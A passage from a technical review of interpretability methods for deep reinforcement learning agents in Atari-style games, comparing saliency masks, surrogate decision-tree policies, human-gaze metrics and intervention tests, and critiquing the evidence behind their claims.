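VisionMask, a more recent mask network, produces a separate map for each available action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), train it with the agent frozen. The agent should still choose its original action when it receives only the pixels in that action's map, and it should score that action lower when it receives the pixels in another map. It should have no preference between actions when it receives only the pixels outside a map. A penalty also limits the size of the maps. VisionMask replaces hidden pixels with the game's background instead of black, which reduces the problem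 with black objects.

Zuo and colleagues compared it with five other methods. The table shows how often the agent chose its original action when given the masked image, along with a deletion score. To compute that score, the program removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the original action. A lower deletion score is better.

| Environment | Same action, blurring | Same action, VisionMask | Deletion, blurring | Deletion, VisionMask |
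|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 95.9% | 56.4% | 20.4% |
| Enduro | 27.4% | 98.7% | 34.6% | 32.9% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 99.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1% | 98.7% | 39.1% | 17.0% |
| VizDoom | 75.2% | 87.8% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 98.1% | 20.9% | 19.8% |

The first measure favours VisionMask because its network is trained to preserve the action, while blurring maps were not designed as masks. On deletion, its lead almost disappears in Enduro and highway driving. Explainer, an earlier mask-learning method for image classifiers, preserved the action in 84.2% to 97.6% of cases. So most of VisionMask's advantage over blurring on the first measure seems to come from learning a mask at all, and less from contrasting the actions.

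Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine game situations with VisionMask's maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. More than 89% said they did. But the participants did not have to predict an action or spot a fault, and they had no other kind of map for comparison. Unlike the Breakout study, this one measured whether people liked the maps rather than whether the maps improved their judgement.

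### Replacing the network with a simpler policy

A surrogate policy is a simple model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the agent. Its fidelity is the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. The surrogate gives a complete rule for acting, which a saliency map does not, so researchers can also have it play the game and measure its score.

SILVER, introduced in 2025, builds such a policy using Shapley values, which divide an output among the features that produced it. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose an output is 0 with no features, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 10 with both. The first feature contributes 4 if added first and 8 if added second, so its value is 6. The second feature's value is 4.

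The original SILVER worked only for simple tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari agents whose encoder reduces the image to 16 numbers. They group states with similar Shapley values into one cluster per action, find a state on the boundary between each pair of clusters, and record what the agent does there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so the surrogate learns from only 36 boundary states.

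Fidelity predicted the score poorly. In Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate chose the same action as the agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, another surrogate agreed with the agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the original agent. A few wrong moves at critical moments can ruin a game, while many disagreements may be harmless.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and trains the surrogate on every state the agent visits. It no longer uses Shapley values to build the surrogate, only to describe the features. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. It leaves out the Atari agents trained with A2C, another learning algorithm, because they always repeated a single action.

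| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

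Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities, although they are only labels. For example, it may output 6.76 and round this to action 7. Logistic regression avoids this problem by scoring each action separately.

The trees seem to preserve performance in Atari, but Qian and colleagues got these scores from full trees, which people can't read. The readable trees they print are cut to three levels of questions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to measure how much such cuts reduce performance, by pruning a tree step by step and recording the reward after each step.

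Even a short tree explains little if its inputs have no clear meaning. One rule in Ms. Pac-Man checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows whether that feature concerns a ghost, a pellet or something else. The encoder that computes the feature is as opaque as before. In LunarLander, the rules make sense because the inputs are physical quantities such as falling speed. However, that task does not involve images, and the trees still lost between 18% and 54% of the return.

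The Atari agents may also have been unusually easy to imitate. The PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man apparently used only four of its nine actions. Its encoder appears to have been limited to 16 features from the start, compared with 512 in the standard network. If so, the method is not purely post-hoc, and it may reduce the agent's own performance somewhat. Neither paper compares these agents with ones that have a wider encoder.

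### Can people use the simpler policy?

Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning for their user study, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. In both studies, participants received a decision tree and feature values from Ms. Pac-Man and said which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. This task tests whether participants can follow a tree, but not whether they understand the agent, since they can compare numbers correctly without knowing what the numbers represent.

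The ReShap study may not have tested ReShap's tree. Its four questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which match the tree from the earlier SILVER study. The printed ReShap tree starts with feature 13 and uses much smaller numbers.

User studies are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring how much time and memory a policy needs to choose an action. These measures would distinguish a short tree from a huge one, but they would not reveal that a tree's features have no names.

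### What each method gives up

Blurring takes a lot of computation. An 80×80 frame needs 256 blurred versions, so making a map for every frame of a 2,000-frame video takes 512,000 extra runs of the agent. SSINet and VisionMask run a mask network only once per frame, but each agent needs its own trained network, and the learned mask may preserve an action without showing why the agent chose it. Reward matching is less faithful to the agent's exact action, and it needs an environment in which it can try both actions from the same state.

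A readable surrogate policy leaves out some of the original agent's detail. Using it only to explain the agent preserves the agent's score, but the surrogate won't always match the agent's behavior. Using the surrogate to choose actions instead removes this mismatch, but performance drops if the surrogate scores lower than the original agent.

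## How can one tell whether a map is readable and true?

Researchers who study the trade-off between readability and performance have usually measured only performance. Many of the agents discussed so far have scores from several games, but the evidence that people can read their maps is a handful of example frames. If a readable encoder scores 5% lower than an ordinary one, nobody can judge whether the loss is worthwhile without knowing how much more people learn from its maps.

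A map can fail because people cannot understand it or because the agent does not use what it highlights. A vague patch over half the screen may be perfectly faithful, while a crisp outline around the ball is misleading if the agent is following something else. Testing whether people understand a map requires people or some record of how people see the game, whereas testing faithfulness requires changing the image or the agent and measuring what happens.

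### Comparing maps with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared their attention masks with human eye movements from Atari-HEAD, a dataset of 44 hours of play in 16 games, recorded with an eye tracker. They ran their agents on the recorded frames and checked whether each mask was bright where the player had looked. Each network input draws on eight recorded frames, so they combined the fixations (the points where the eyes came to rest) from all eight.

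Their first measure was normalised scanpath saliency (NSS). It rescales the map s to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives ŝ, then averages the rescaled brightness over the fixations:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\hat{s}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}}$$

where f is the number of fixations at each pixel. Suppose 10 of a map's 100 pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the bright pixels become 3 and the dark ones −0.33. A map that catches every fixation scores 3, one that catches half scores 1.33, and one that misses them all scores −0.33. Fixations scattered at random would give 0 on average.

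The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the map differs from a blurred record of the fixations, treating both as probability distributions. A score of zero means a perfect match, and the penalty is largest where people looked but the map is almost dark.

The third measure, shuffled AUC, is the probability that the map is brighter at a point the player looked at in this frame than at a point the player looked at in some other frame. Players often look near the middle of the screen, so a map that is always bright in the middle can do well on NSS without responding to the game, but its shuffled AUC will be about 0.5, which is chance.

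The table shows NSS for four of the agents, and shuffled AUC for Sparse, which has coarse maps, and Dense, which has sharp ones.

| Game | DAQN, NSS | RS-PPO, NSS | Sparse, NSS | Dense, NSS | Sparse, shuffled AUC | Dense, shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
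| Seaquest | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.66 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

No agent did best overall, and each of the four had the highest NSS in at least one game. Nikulin and colleagues describe Dense's maps as crisp and easy to interpret, but Dense scored below chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. These two scores contradict their statement that all their models did better than random. Both scores varied widely between training runs (by 0.19 and 0.56), however, so it is safer to conclude only that Dense did no better than chance in those games.

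On shuffled AUC, however, Dense beat Sparse in four of the five games, including Ms. Pac-Man. The two metrics may differ partly because drawing overlapping receptive fields brightens the middle of a coarse map, which would raise Sparse's NSS but not its shuffled AUC. Sparse's shuffled AUC is close to 0.5 in every game except Space Invaders.

NSS also makes a sharp map's score depend more on exact placement. If only one pixel in 100 is bright, a direct hit scores almost 10, but a bright patch that misses the fixation by one pixel scores about 0. So whether sharper maps look more human depends on the game and the measure.

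### Is human gaze the right target?

Players' gaze is a reasonable guide to what matters in a game if the players are good. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Atari-HEAD players could take their time over each frame and scored about 35 times as much as the human players in earlier research on Atari agents.

Guo and colleagues trained ordinary PPO agents on six games and made saliency maps by blurring parts of the game image. They compared these maps with the output of a network trained to predict human gaze, which let them also study situations that no expert had been in. The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. During training, game score and similarity to gaze rose together, with an average correlation of 0.813.

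Trained agents resembled one another far more than they resembled people. Maps from agents that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of 0.924. The gaze predictor correlates imperfectly with real gaze (0.562), but this probably explains only part of the difference.

People can also keep track of things without looking at them. A player remembers how many lives are left and rarely glances at the counter, whereas a network without memory has to get the number from the screen every time. Guo and colleagues therefore treat a human fixation as a sign that something matters, but don't assume that what people didn't look at is unimportant. They prefer the KL divergence because it mainly penalises an agent for ignoring what people looked at.

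Experiments with the discount factor show how an accurate map can score poorly when compared with human gaze. In Breakout, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while one with 0.9999, which gives distant rewards much more weight, attended to the number of lives. A faithful map of the second agent has to highlight the lives counter, so it would match human gaze less closely than an inaccurate map that highlighted the ball.

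Human-like attention does not guarantee a sensible decision. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like in these frames than in ordinary play, which suggests that the agent had overlooked something. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, they were more human-like. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent attended to the ghost, as a person would, but still ran into it.

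Comparing maps with human gaze is therefore more useful for finding puzzling frames than for grading encoders. It also doesn't test understanding directly, because people may learn little from a map that matches their own gaze. The Breakout study with hint pixels came closer to testing understanding, since students had to judge which of two agents had the sounder strategy. User studies of surrogate policies mostly asked people to follow a decision tree rather than read a map.

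### Removing what the map leaves dark

If an agent relies on the bright parts of its mask, removing the dark parts should do little harm. Mott and colleagues tested this, as mentioned earlier, by removing every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one and rescaling the rest to add up to one. The trained agent then played each of four games 15 times with this cutoff and 15 times without it. They concluded that performance did not degrade. Weighting each game by its precision gives a combined score of about 93% of the original, with an uncertainty of about 7 points. This is consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of 15%.

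The test is also easier to pass when a mask is diffuse. If a head spreads its weight evenly over all 540 positions, every weight equals the largest one and the cutoff removes nothing. The test only shows that the bright regions are enough to play well. Some of them might be unnecessary, and removing bright regions while leaving the dark ones would have checked this.

Mott and colleagues tested whether attention to a new object leads to action by pasting a fish into the Seaquest image. They changed only the image, not the game itself, so the agent's shots could not destroy the fish. The agent fired at it, turned away, then turned back and fired again at the fish, which was still there. They compared this with the same sequence without the fish.

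This is one example in one game, but the agent's architecture makes it more convincing. All information about the frame passes through the attention-weighted sums, so the agent could not have reacted to the fish without giving it some weight. The same experiment would be weaker evidence with an agent whose mask only scales the features, because later layers could still detect a fish whose features the mask had scaled down.

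### Testing the story told about a map

Researchers seldom run such tests. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found that 11 of them made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 in total. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, such as that it was aiming at a target. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with an experiment, and one of those experiments only collected more saliency maps.

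Nine of the 46 claims rested on built-in attention masks, and none of the nine had been tested. These claims include Mott and colleagues' trip wires and Nikulin and colleagues' suggestion that their agent sees shooting through a tunnel in the Breakout wall as a good strategy. The fish and the removal of small weights support the masks in general, but they do not show that an agent uses a bright spot beside its ship as a trip wire.

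In one of the exceptions, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they tested this by putting an extra pellet right beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet, which supported their suspicion.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that continue running after a researcher moves objects or changes the score. Blurring or pasting pixels, by contrast, can produce an image the game would never show. The agents had the standard Atari encoder, and the researchers made three kinds of post-hoc map for each situation.

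The first explanation, that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, came from Breakout, where the map was bright at a gap in the bricks. If this were right, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. But the patch faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the faded patch.

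In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character. The researchers suspected that the agent was using the score to track its progress along its route. To test this, they reset the display to zero at intervals, showed random numbers, froze it and made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as bright as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was below 0.3 for every kind of map.

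The last explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. In blurring maps from ordinary play, nearer enemies were slightly brighter, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies on purpose, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that changes during play, such as where in the maze the enemies tend to be, may have produced the original pattern.

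Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. Their experiments undermine the explanations drawn from the maps more than the maps themselves. In Amidar, changing the score changed how the agent played, so the map correctly showed that the agent used the score, but it could not show what the agent used it for. In Breakout, a patch that depends on the tunnel's position may accurately reflect an agent that never learned the general idea of a tunnel. The experiments tested only post-hoc maps, so they give reason for caution about attention masks but don't measure how reliable those masks are.

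### Adding up attention by object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to make saliency maps harder to over-interpret. They replace each map with one number per object, compare agents under controlled conditions, track the numbers through training, relate them to behaviour and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

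Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the network's output among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total the same. The attention that an agent gives to object o is then

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

X is a fixed set of 50 frames in which the researchers labelled the objects, and S contains the units in the last hidden layer that together carry 90% of the relevance. R_k is unit k's share of the output, and the last sum is the share of that unit's relevance that falls on the object's pixels. For example, if a unit carries half of the output and 40% of its relevance falls on the ball, the unit adds 0.2 to the ball's total for that frame.

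Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. All the agents had the same network architecture. In Breakout, attention moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle early in training, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The algorithms later diverged, with DQN and its relative QR-DQN putting about 60% of their attention on the bricks, and PPO and A2C about 20%.

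To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while PPO and A2C lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. In the normal game, QR-DQN had scored about the same as PPO and A2C, roughly 400 points, so one could not have predicted its weakness from its score.

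This is much stronger evidence than an example frame. The profiles predicted which agents a specific change would harm, and the control ruled out that any change of that size would do the same. Still, the Breakout result compares only four algorithms, two on each side, and it does not show that agents trained with the same algorithm are more fragile when they attend more to the bricks. Large objects also receive more relevance because they have more pixels, so the 60% can be compared with another agent's 20% on the same frames, but not with the same agent's figure for the ball.

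The second experiment used a custom Pong with two balls. Agents attended mostly to the first ball when only that ball affected the reward. Agents that also earned reward for hitting the second ball with their paddle shifted their attention to the second ball. Twenty agents of each kind then played 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. They usually went for the ball that had received more of their attention, even after the balls had swapped colours.

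Agents that received no reward for the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes went after it. A person looking at a single map might have dismissed the attention on that ball as noise.

The main findings from both experiments held up with two gradient methods and with blurring. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as an object, and a sum over an object's pixels leaves out relations such as distance and speed. The sum would show, for instance, how much a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle, but not that the agent compares that paddle's height with its own.

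### A machine whose workings are known

Interventions show whether an explanation predicts the agent's behaviour, but there is still no full account of the network to check the explanation against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) instead uses a system that is complicated but completely understood. The idea comes from a 2017 neuroscience study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard methods for studying brains to a microprocessor. Their results looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip was organised. The Atari's processor is a cheaper version of the same chip.

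The researchers rebuilt the whole console twice so that gradients can flow from the screen back to the program, the memory and the joystick. On all 64 games tested, both versions match a standard emulator in every byte of working memory and every pixel. Because the true path from cause to effect is known, they can check whether an explanation method is right or wrong.

The paper demonstrates this with the joystick in Space Invaders, whose effect is obvious. The ordinary gradient is zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number of pixels, which an infinitely small push on the joystick does not change. A saliency map made from this gradient would therefore indicate that the joystick has no effect on the screen. When the researchers used a smooth approximation of the position to compute gradients, all of the sensitivity to pushing right fell on the cannon. The method also gave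 equal and opposite values for left and right, and zero for up and down.

So a widely used kind of explanation can be completely wrong about a simple mechanism, and an empty map does not prove the absence of an effect. But the researchers designed their repair for a spot where they knew the gradient was failing, which nobody can do when the mechanism is still unknown. They acknowledge that they have not ranked explanation methods or studied a trained agent.

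Studying the console can only show how the game produces the image, so an agent's network would still be unexplained. The console could still improve experiments on agents, because a researcher could change an enemy's position in its memory, get exactly the picture that the game would draw, and check whether the agent's map and actions change together.

### Testing the claim that clearer masks are more interpretable

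Pham and Cangelosi claim that their encoder's masks are more interpretable than those produced by Mott and colleagues' agent or by a version of their own encoder with overlapping convolutions. They make this claim "intuitively", because the masks look clear and accurate.

The masks are accurate in the sense that each weight belongs to a known tile, which takes no experiment to confirm. Pham and Cangelosi report no gaze comparison, no study with participants and no intervention on the masks, so it is unknown whether the masks help people understand the agent better or whether the agent depends on the bright tiles. Dense's maps also looked clear, but in two games they matched human gaze no better than chance.

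The version with overlapping convolutions would be a good control for such tests, because it differs only in the first stage and plays about as well. Researchers could keep only the brightest 20 of the 196 tiles, then 40, and so on, and record the score and how often the agent still chooses the same action. Repeating this with equal numbers of randomly chosen tiles would show how much of any loss comes from blanking out parts of the image. If the agent played as well with random tiles as with bright ones, the mask would be a poor guide to what it uses, even if it looked sharp.

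Comparing the masks with those from an untrained copy of the encoder would also be useful. Guo and colleagues found that even untrained networks respond to conspicuous parts of the image. If an untrained encoder's masks also outlined the objects on a plain Atari background, much of the clarity would come from the tiles and the game's graphics rather than from anything the agent had learned.

Researchers could measure readability by following the hint-pixel study. They could train some agents to depend on a planted clue, show people the masks from each encoder, and count how often those people identify the faulty agent. Each encoder's readability score could then be compared with its game score.
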